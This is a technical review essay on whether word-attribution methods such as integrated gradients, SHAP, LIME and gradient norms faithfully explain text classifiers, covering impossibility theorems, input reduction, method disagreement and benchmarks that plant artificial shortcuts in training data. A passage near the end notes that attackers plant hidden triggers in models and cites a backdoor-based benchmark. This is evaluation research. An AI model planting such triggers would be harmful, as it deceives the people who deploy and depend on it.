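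Suppose a model has one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then forces the score to equal the whole change in output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that the same holds in a model with many features if only one of them affects the output and the method gives the others a score of 0. Four such models show how little the score can reveal:

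| Model | Score | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 |
| The smaller of 2x and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 2x² | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.22 |

The first three models get the same score, but near the input, one model's output rises with x, another's falls and the third's stays flat. An analyst who took a positive score to mean that increasing x increases the output would be right only about f. x can also matter when its score is 0, because the last model gets that score and its output changes faster near the input than f's does.

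The score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1, so it doesn't reflect that g rises to 1.125 at x = 0.75 and then falls. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the score of any complete and linear method that ignores irrelevant features equals the slope at the input times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that comes from the model's curvature and is zero if the model is linear. For f this is 1 × 1 + 0 = 1. For g it is −1 × 1 + 2 = 1, so the remainder makes the score positive even though the slope at the input is negative.

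### The general theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every input, under two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over a range around its current value, with some baseline values outside the range the analyst is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in a given way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

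For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Its output matches that behaviour near the input and continues outwards as a straight line. The slope of that line determines the output at the baseline, so it can be set to produce the chosen score.

Now suppose an analyst has a rule that turns scores into verdicts on whether the output falls as the feature rises. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a falling model, and its specificity is the probability that it clears a rising one, both for the models on which it does worst. The theorem states that

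specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit. So no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem concerns what an analyst can conclude from the scores of integrated gradients and SHAP, both of which satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

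The guarantee covers the worst case, and trained networks might rarely come close to it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. They took models of the form axⁿ − x, drew the coefficient a from a normal distribution, and concluded that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. But their proof treats the average baseline value as 0, which the stated result doesn't require, and the error rate depends a lot on the baseline. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which the stated result allows, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

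Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

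### Which questions the scores can answer

None of these experiments used text, and a word can't be increased by 10%. An analyst is more likely to ask what would happen if the word were missing. If the baseline stands for a missing word, a score of 1 is correct for both f and g, since resetting x to 0 lowers either output by 1. The theorem is about small changes near the input, so it doesn't cover replacing the input with the baseline.

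With several words, integrated gradients can still give the wrong answer because, unlike occlusion, it can't distinguish a model that needs both of two words from one that needs only one of them.

The effect of replacing a word is harder to predict. Thousands of words could fill the same position, and Bilodeau and colleagues state without proof that their theorem extends to features with more than a few distinct values. If it does, Mudrakarta and colleagues were right to test their replacements instead of relying on the scores.

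Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then choosing a method that answers it. For a small enough change to the input, the gradient can reliably separate models that respond to it from models that barely do. For larger changes, they suggest running the model many times on altered inputs. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate, a large effect must extend over a range of values, so random trials will eventually find it. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect an effect more than 90% of the time and never give a false positive.

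The surest way to avoid the theorem's limits is to test the model directly, which the sceptics already recommend. Giving up completeness does not guarantee success. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method designed to be incomplete, partly because of the theorem, but gradients and LIME are also incomplete and still failed on the images.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it leaves the analyst with a simpler set of possible models than the prediction alone did. They measure simplicity by how poorly the models in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have a given slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. Anchors are uninformative about decision trees of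 unlimited depth.

Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data. They also show that the explanations would be informative if the developer established that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Few developers of language models could currently do either.

However, this argument is a weaker objection to word scores than it seems, because it also applies to behavioural tests. If a model could be any function at all, one test wouldn't reveal much about the rest of its behaviour. The result is a good reason not to generalise from one input, whatever the evidence. Unlike word scores, though, a test does settle the case that was tried.

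### Questions cut down to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) raise a more concrete objection in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. If low-scoring words are unimportant, deleting them should leave the words that the model needs. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly scores the words and deletes the lowest-scoring one for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The scores are gradient times input, which they found selected the same words as scoring each word by removing it. They also tried deleting other low-scoring words to find even shorter inputs.

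Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments". After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

A second model predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It predicted that "Two man is dancing on the street" contradicts "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street". When the first sentence was reduced to "dancing", the model still predicted a contradiction, though its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.71. The third model answered questions about photographs.

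The reduced inputs averaged 2.3 words for the paragraphs, 1.5 for the sentence pairs and 2.3 for the photographs. The models' confidence fell slightly on the paragraphs and sentence pairs and rose on the photographs. Feng and colleagues then showed one group of people the original versions of 200 inputs per task that the models had classified correctly, and showed another group the reduced versions.

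| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about paragraphs (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Sentence pairs: follows | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Sentence pairs: neither | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Sentence pairs: contradicts | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Questions about photographs | 76.1% | 40.6% |

By design, the models gave the same correct answers to both versions. People compared each reduced input with one of the same length made by deleting words at random. They were split roughly evenly over which was better, except on questions about photographs, where 61.6% preferred the reduced input.

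### Is the fault in the scores or the model?

The low scores were accurate, even though the fragments at first seem to discredit them, because the model kept its answer each time a low-scoring word was deleted. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" scored lowest, and the model gave the same answer without it. The passage said where both teams had practised, so without that word a person could not tell which team the question was about. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model was at fault, and that a low score for "Broncos" would have exposed the problem.

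They attribute the fragments mainly to overconfidence, because training had never taught the models to be less certain about nonsense. The paragraph model had to select some words as its answer even when the question was just "did", so only its high confidence is surprising.

If the models were to blame, changing them should help even if the scoring method stays the same. Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs while still answering ordinary ones correctly. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's F1 on the reduced paragraph questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, and their accuracy on the reduced photograph questions rose from 40.6% to 51.9%. The changes for sentence pairs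 were small, and accuracy fell slightly for pairs in the "neither" class. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't produce longer fragments, so it mattered which words were removed.

Some of the fragments also seem to reflect patterns in the data. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentence pairs to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guesses among three labels. Perhaps both models had learned which words tend to go with which labels in that dataset.

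Still, an analyst can't use a list of scores to predict what will happen when several words disappear, because each score describes a word's role while the other words are present. The words that remained after the removals often hadn't scored high in the original question. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. Such changes can happen even in a sensible model. If either of two words is enough for an answer, occlusion gives both a score of 0, but once one is removed, the other becomes essential.

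Feng and colleagues add that some faults show up only after several deletions, so the highlights on the full question can look reasonable even though the model would give the same answer to a meaningless fragment. Their experiment supports using scores to search for weaknesses, as input reduction does, but counts against treating one set of highlights as the reason for an answer. All three models predate today's large language models, which may produce quite different fragments.

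### Methods that rank the same words differently

An analyst who accepts these limits still has to pick a method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mostly about the top features, their order and their signs. They didn't expect the scores to match, since methods use different scales.

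Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news articles into four topics, then measured how much six word-scoring methods disagreed on 7,600 test texts. They compared the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of an average text. Feature agreement is the share of these words that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts a word only if both methods put it in the same position. If one method ranks three words as "goal", "match", "team" and another as "match", "goal", "team", feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3.

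For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, which is an overstatement because two methods can choose the same 11 words but rank nearly all of them differently. Feature agreement, which ignores order, was 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input, one of the better pairs. Two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.25 on feature agreement and 0.02 on rank agreement. The methods therefore share some information, but not enough for an analyst to treat them as interchangeable.

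The researchers then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts reoffending from seven features. Participants chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and 32% appealed to intuition about the features. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against choosing by intuition, which is also risky because someone who controls a model can make its scores look harmless.

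Krishna and colleagues' best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements between explanations or no way of resolving them. It comes from only 14 people who had met such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no answer. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it is telling that only two people suggested measuring how well the explanations matched the model.

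Later work has found similar disagreement in newer systems. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) reports that, on transformers, different methods systematically favour different classes of words. The methods agreed more when the researchers compared phrases instead of single words, and when they let the number of top words vary with the text. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found strong disagreement in systems that summarise articles, and more agreement when the researchers explained one segment of an article at a time. Some of that increase would happen by chance, because two methods that each pick four words are more likely to overlap in a short passage than in a long one.

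*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explanation methods agree more. This could make the model easier to explain if it also becomes smoother, but agreement alone doesn't make the scores faithful, since several methods can miss the same thing.

The best reply to the sceptics is that many of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences to choices such as the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and what counts as removing a feature. For example, occlusion and integrated gradients scored the minimum of two numbers differently, but each score was correct for what its method measures. An analyst who wants to know what happens when a word is removed therefore has a reason beyond taste to prefer occlusion.

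This reply is weaker when two methods are meant to answer the same question, or when the analyst only wants to know which words the model relies on. Researchers then need a model for which they already know the right answer, because inspecting the highlights more closely can't show whether they are correct. They can make such a model by planting a shortcut in its training data.

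## Do the scores point at the words the model uses?

An absurd-looking score can come from a bad method or a bad model, and the inventors of integrated gradients found no experiment that could distinguish the two. The usual ways of grading scores can't distinguish them either. Many researchers compare the scores with words that people marked as important, as *LIME-LLM* (2026) does for 150 texts, but this penalizes a method for correctly reporting that the model relied on an absurd word. Others check whether the scores add up to the change in output, but Sarpong and Commey observe that any method with completeness passes this test automatically. Still others delete the top-scoring words and measure the drop in output, but this gives the model texts unlike those it was trained on. Bastings and colleagues report that using such tests in place of a known right answer has led researchers to recommend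 different methods.

A more direct approach is to build a network by hand, so that its workings are known from the start. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) did this for simple tasks on strings of symbols. The networks solved the tasks perfectly, yet all five scoring methods tested gave wrong heatmaps. This is a bad sign for the methods, but hand-built networks may differ from trained ones in ways that affect the scores.

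### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues trained ordinary networks on real data in which they had hidden a shortcut of their own. They invented words that never occurred in the data, such as "zeroa" and "onea", added them to the model's vocabulary, and chose one of three rules:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| One word | "zeroa" means label 0 and "onea" means label 1 |
| Word in context | The same, but only if another invented word is also in the text |
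| Ordered pair | If both words are in the text, the one that comes first decides the label |

The two-word rules imitate shortcuts that models learn from real data. For example, when a review contains "3 out of 10", some sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of it. The "3" means nothing by itself, and the same words in another order would not signal a bad review.

To plant a shortcut, the researchers took random texts from the dataset, inserted the invented words at random positions, and labeled each text by the rule, regardless of what it said. Under the ordered-pair rule, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 (negative). These extra texts made each dataset 20% larger. The researchers didn't tune this proportion, but they wanted enough examples for the model to learn the rule and few enough that it would still learn the original task.

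For the two-word rules, they also put single invented words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so "a charming and zeroa fun movie" stays positive. The model therefore has to check for both words instead of treating every text with a strange word as a special case.

They then required the model to apply the rule almost perfectly to new texts that all contained the shortcut, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7%. They also required a model of the same design, trained only on the original data, to do no better than chance on the same texts, and it got 50%. Since the labels had nothing to do with what the reviews said, the first model could only have got the answers from the invented words. On ordinary test texts, the models with a planted shortcut lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on average, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the shortcut.

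A low score for the invented words might be defensible in about half of these texts, because the review's own sentiment agrees with the planted label and either one would be enough to produce the model's answer. But when Bastings and colleagues repeated the test on texts where the shortcut contradicted the original label, the results were very similar.

The last step is to score the words and see where the planted ones rank. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that were planted, looking at only the top word for the one-word rule and the top two for the others. If a method ranks one planted word first and the other tenth, its precision is 0.5. The researchers also recorded how many words an analyst would have to read from the top of the list to find every planted word, which is ten in this example.

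### The best method depends on the network

Bastings and colleagues planted each shortcut in three datasets: short film reviews, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. This gave nine tests each for BERT and an LSTM. The averages below are calculated from their full results.

| Precision over nine tests | BERT, average | BERT, lowest | LSTM, average | LSTM, lowest |
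|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Plain average of the gradient | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

(The placeholder is the marker that stands for a hidden word in BERT and for an unknown word in the LSTM.)

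For BERT, the gradient norm had a nearly perfect score of 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine tests. Its lowest score, 0.87, was for the word in context in long reviews. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the setting its inventors recommend for text, never scored above 0.59. Other researchers had called the gradient norm unsuitable because it has no sign.

The methods ranked very differently on the LSTM, where the gradient norm did worse than every method except the plain average. With the two-word shortcuts, it typically found one planted word and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has residual connections, which carry information directly past each layer, but they did not test this.

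An easy test can also give false confidence. On the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.0 for the one-word shortcut in all three datasets. For the word in context, it fell to 0.76 on short reviews and 0.35 on long ones. To find both planted words in a long review, an analyst would have had to read 212 words down the list on average, compared with 161 if the words were in random order.

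A result worse than random suggests that the method gave one of the planted words a strongly negative score. Bastings and colleagues ranked words from most to least supportive of the prediction, so such a word counts as a miss, even though it would stand out in a coloured display. This ranking favours the gradient norm, which is never negative. The signed methods might have done better if words had been ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, but the paper doesn't report that ranking.

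### Small choices that change the result

The gradient norm and the plain average are computed from the same slopes, but on BERT the norm is nearly perfect and the average is poor. If a word's slopes are 3 and −3, their average is 0 but their norm is about 4.2, so averaging can give a score near zero to a word the model is very sensitive to. In BERT the slopes may cancel completely. One of its earliest steps subtracts the average of each word's embedding from every entry in that embedding, so raising all the entries by the same amount before this step doesn't change the output. Slopes measured before the step must therefore add up to zero for every word, apart from rounding errors.

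The choice of baseline matters just as much for integrated gradients. For the one-word shortcut in short reviews, the method's precision on BERT was 0.29 with a baseline of zero and 0.71 with the placeholder. With a baseline made of the filler that pads short inputs, precision was 0.79 in that test but only 0.14 for the ordered pair. With the zero baseline, integrated gradients matched gradient times input to two decimal places in all nine BERT tests, so averaging over 100 or 1,000 points brought no improvement.

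Most classifiers compute a raw score, called a logit, and convert it into a probability. The analyst also has to choose which of the two to explain. For the one-word shortcut in Wikipedia comments, integrated gradients with the placeholder had a precision of 0.70 when applied to the logit and 0.28 when applied to the probability. The gradient norm gave the same results for both.

LIME's results depend on what replaces the missing words. For the word in context in short reviews, the result was 0.88 with the unknown-word marker, 0.62 with the hidden-word marker and 0.63 with the words deleted. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the unknown-word marker appears in BERT's training on the task, but the hidden-word marker doesn't.

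Analysts normally have no right answer to guide these choices. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left integrated gradients out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* partly for this reason. Others pick a setting anyway. *DBR* (2025), which aims to make models rely less on shortcuts, identifies shortcut words by the norm of each word's integrated gradients. Bastings and colleagues did not test that combination, so their figures for integrated gradients are little evidence of how well it works.

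The way a model was trained can also affect how accurate its explanations are. *GECOBench* (2024) tested explanations of several versions of BERT that classified texts by gender. The explanations were more accurate when training had also adjusted the model's word embeddings, even among versions that classified the texts equally well.

### Testing a method before relying on it

Before trusting any method on a model, a developer should plant a shortcut of the suspected kind in a copy of it. Someone who suspects that a review classifier relies on ratings like "3 out of 10" could plant a rule that depends on the order of two words, since ratings also depend on several words in order. After checking that the copy has learned the rule, the developer would try several methods and settings, then use the one that best finds the planted shortcut to look for real ones in the original. This is practical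 for small models, as the whole study by Bastings and colleagues took 35 hours on specialised chips.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of words decides BERT's answer. They add that the test should be repeated for shortcuts based on grammar or on overlap between two texts. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also altered datasets to create a known answer. They found faults in all three kinds of method they examined, and recommend such a test for every new method.

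The published figures are a weaker guide than a developer's own test. Each comes from one run of one trained model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. All the texts were in English, all the tasks had two labels, and all the shortcuts were visible as words. The planted words were unusually easy to find because they were new to the model and predicted the label perfectly. A name that only tends to appear in positive reviews could be much harder to find.

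The test also measures only how often a method misses words that the model uses. Every text contained a shortcut that the model used, so the results don't show how often a method gives a high score to a word that the model ignores. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) found that some methods make this mistake more often than others, but it tested them on images. A developer could check for the mistake in text by inserting the invented words into texts for a model that never learned the rule, where those words should score low.

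### Scoring words in the training data

Some shortcuts don't involve any particular word. A model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another may output "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. It would then wrongly classify "The banker is in a tall building" as implying "The banker is tall." Highlighting words in this pair can't reveal the shortcut, because every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first.

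*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) looks for such patterns in the training data. It finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then scores the words in them. The two sentences in a training pair usually differ in some words. If the words they share keep scoring highest, the analyst can see that the model relies on overlap. On 1,000 test pairs built to expose this shortcut, the highest-scoring word in the training example was a shared one 38% to 81% of the time, depending on the combination of methods, compared with 17% for a random choice.

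They also looked for a shortcut that can be found with word scores alone. They took 100 film reviews that contained a numerical rating and checked how often a number was among the five highest-scoring words. Integrated gradients ranked a number in the top five for 78% of the reviews, and the averaged gradient did so for 64%. The six combined methods ranged from 48% to 99%, and only three beat integrated gradients. An analyst who picked a combination without knowing the answer could easily have done worse than with plain word scores.

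This test is less strict than one with a planted shortcut because the model only partly relied on the ratings. Replacing them with the most misleading rating possible changed 38% of the predictions. Where the prediction did not change, a method may have been right to rank the rating sixth.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then planted adjectives, first names and pronouns in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to identify them. The students found 47.0% of them with the combined method, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 3.7% when they saw only the influential training examples. This order is believable, since it is hard to find an unknown pattern by reading whole reviews, and most students soon gave up. But with only nine students, we can't be confident about the gap between the two better methods.

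The comparison may also understate how useful word scores are. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the components of each word's gradient to keep the sign, which was one of the worst choices for BERT in the tests with planted shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues blame that choice for the precision of only 12–13% that Pezeshkpour and colleagues got when looking for one-word shortcuts in short reviews. The students might have done better with the gradient norm, with or without the training examples.

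Later work on larger models found a related problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) built a benchmark in which researchers know which training documents caused a language model's behaviour. The evidence in each of these documents was concentrated in a few words or pieces of words. Standard methods average over the whole document, which dilutes that evidence. Counting only the highest-scoring pieces reduced the problem.

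### What happens on newer models

Two studies from 2025 suggest that the results for BERT don't carry over to more recent designs. Arras and colleagues tested the scores on subject-verb agreement, where grammar determines which word a model should rely on. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, so a model that chooses "are" over "is" should be relying on "keys". They collected about 29,000 examples from real text. When a model chose the right verb form, they checked whether one of the two highest-scoring pieces of text belonged to the verb's subject.

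| Subject among the top two | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |
| Gradient norm | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |

AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and ALTI-Logit splits the output into contributions from the model's parts. The gradient norm tied for first on BERT but was barely better than chance on Llama, a newer model from Meta. It did no better on a version of Llama three times as large. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods changes so much between models that share most of their components.

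Their known answer, that the model uses the subject, is an assumption, because nobody built it into the model. A model could instead choose a singular or plural verb based on a word like "these". But AttnLRP usually found the subject in the same Llama model, which would be unlikely if Llama weren't using it. Labelling the wrong word as the subject is a bigger danger. An earlier study made this mistake in sentences with several clauses, and Arras and colleagues found that correcting it raised one method's score on another measure from about 0.60 to 0.81.

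Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more realistic shortcut in GPT-2. They had one actor appear only in positive film reviews and another only in negative ones, and put them in 0.3% of the training reviews. When they inserted the actor from the negative reviews into positive ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. Even when an actor appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy on reviews of the opposite sentiment fell by 4 points.

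They then scored the actor's name in 1,000 reviews, replaced it with a random name, and scored that too. A good method should give the actor's name clearly higher scores than the random name. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients. The researchers ignored the sign of the scores, so negative scores can't explain the weak result for integrated gradients. They did not test the gradient norm.

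The researchers' own method did best overall. It finds the attention heads (parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text) whose output favours one label, then credits the words those heads took information from. It needs one run of the model, whereas LIME needed 3,000. But the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, so it had an advantage here. They warn that it could mislead when a model processes a sentence properly, because the information may have collected at the final full stop, and the method would then credit the full stop.

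Findings on integrated gradients are mixed for larger models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that it "performs poorly for LLMs" because part of the path from the baseline to the input passes through embeddings unlike any in training. *GrAInS* (2025) found it the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried for choosing words to use in steering a model's behaviour. A method could be good enough for that and still rank a shortcut too low for an analyst to notice.

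### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would plant shortcuts in a current language model and vary their strength, as Eshuijs and colleagues did. Ranking a perfect clue first is an easy test for a scoring method. A more informative test would check whether the scores for a name are higher in a model where the name lowers accuracy by 30 points than in one where it lowers accuracy by 4. The techniques for planting shortcuts exist, since attackers already plant hidden triggers in models, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses such triggers to grade scoring methods.

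The researchers should choose each method's settings on one set of shortcuts and grade it on another, since otherwise the method with the most settings has the most chances to look good. They should train several copies of each model, including some that never learned the shortcut, to count false alarms. They should also rank the words by score both with and without the sign. The training data should include texts with only some of the planted words, so that removing one produces a kind of text the model has seen before. This meets the condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a fair test should use only changes covered in training.

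Such an experiment would show which methods can find a shortcut that decides or at least influences the answer, but it could not show whether they rank the ordinary words of a text correctly, because nobody knows the right order.

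## Do people draw the right conclusions from highlighted words?

A word score can be correct and still mislead the person who reads it. How likely this is depends on what the person is trying to do, and studies often mix three different tasks. The first is predicting what the model will output for another text. The second is checking a suspected fault, such as a review classifier relying on actors' names. The third is looking for faults without suspecting any beforehand. Word scores are attractive for debugging because they might reveal unsuspected faults, but most of the direct evidence on whether they do comes from work on images.

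### Predicting what a model will do

A test that asks people to predict a model's output can easily overstate how much explanations help. If people see an explanation of the input they are asked about, it can reveal the answer, because LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability. If the model is usually right, people can also do well by answering the question themselves. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided both problems by explaining some inputs and testing people on others, and by choosing test inputs on which the model was right only half the time.

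The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a neural network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and others with one that used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, the students studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the other test, they saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted its output after a program had changed some of the words or table entries. They did this once without explanations and once with them.

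Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the text model's outputs and 70.7% of the table model's. With LIME, accuracy rose by 11.3 points for the table model but only 1.0 point for the text model. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation on both models, and only LIME on the table model clearly helped. Even that result could be luck, because if no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce a result this strong about 13% of the time. Practice may also have helped, since no group did both rounds without explanations.

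LIME's effect on accuracy for text is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. LIME could therefore have helped moderately without the study detecting it. Anchors, which are if-then rules, had led to very accurate predictions when students could decline to answer. Here, students had to answer every time, and Anchors raised accuracy on text by only 1.7 points.

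Two examples show when the scores help. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave "funny" and "moment" enough weight to outweigh "sucks". The altered sentence kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a reader could work out that the prediction would stay positive. The model also classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five words in that sentence tiny scores, which suggested that changing them would hardly matter. But the altered sentence had "devoid" in place of "human", and the prediction became negative. LIME had scored only the words in the original sentence, so its scores held no information about "devoid".

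The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. On text, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8, although it barely helped the students predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly. A study that only asks people whether they like the highlights can't show whether they understood the model.

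### Editing a text to change the verdict

Predicting a model's output may be too hard a test, since a person may learn that the model reacts to certain words without being able to add up their effects. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) report that people in an earlier study could predict the output of a simple linear model with two features but not one with eight. They therefore asked participants to edit hotel reviews so that a classifier became less confident in its verdict of genuine or fake.

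This task suits the purpose because people can identify fake reviews only about 60% of the time, while the researchers' version of BERT was right 89.8% of the time, so participants had few firm opinions of their own to confuse with the model's. The 173 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, were in seven groups. For each review, they guessed the model's verdict and then had up to three minutes to edit the text while watching the model's confidence change. They could rephrase sentences or remove incidental details, but not change what the review said about the stay.

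Each worker edited 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training ones. Five groups worked with BERT:

| Shown during training only | Verdicts changed, training | Verdicts changed, test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a linear copy of BERT | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

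None of the explanations made the workers significantly better at guessing verdicts. Integrated gradients helped them edit during training, while the highlights were visible, but not afterwards. The training results matter more for debugging, because an analyst can keep the highlights open.

LIME did not help workers even while they could see its highlights, although they followed them closely. Of the first substitutions they made in each review, 67% were in the top fifth of words by LIME score. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words that integrated gradients had highlighted. The problem was probably LIME's scores more than how workers used them.

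Workers did best with explanations from a much simpler model. Arora and colleagues trained a linear classifier, with one fixed weight per word, to reproduce BERT's verdicts on about 13,700 other reviews, and it matched 88.2% of them. They used its weights as highlights and also gave one group the 20 strongest words for each verdict. That group changed 31.6% of the verdicts in the test, compared with 12.4% for workers who had seen no explanation.

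This is encouraging for word scores, because the list is made of them. But each weight in the list summarises thousands of reviews, whereas LIME and integrated gradients described one review at a time, and people seem to find it hard to summarise many reviews in their heads. Workers may also have copied the list down, which would be harder to do with highlights. No group saw a similar list made from integrated gradients, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one would have worked as well.

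The remaining two groups worked with a linear classifier trained directly on the reviews. Its weights are faithful by construction, so any failure to learn from them must come from the reader or the task. Workers who saw the weights changed 36.7% of the verdicts during training, compared with 8.2% for those who didn't. In the test, when the highlights were gone, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%, so even perfectly faithful highlights taught people little they could use without them. Workers who had seen the weights also reduced the model's confidence slightly more in the test, but the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about whether that difference was significant at the 5% level.

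### Faults that nobody had mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know which fault to look for. They tested only image models, which they trained on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the images it had put in other classes to that class once the signal was added to them.

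When an image contained the tag, the highlights usually marked it. Highlights from integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.79 to a map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, the similarity was 0.17 to 0.31. People could therefore use the method to confirm a suspicion about the tag, but not reliably to confirm one about the blur.

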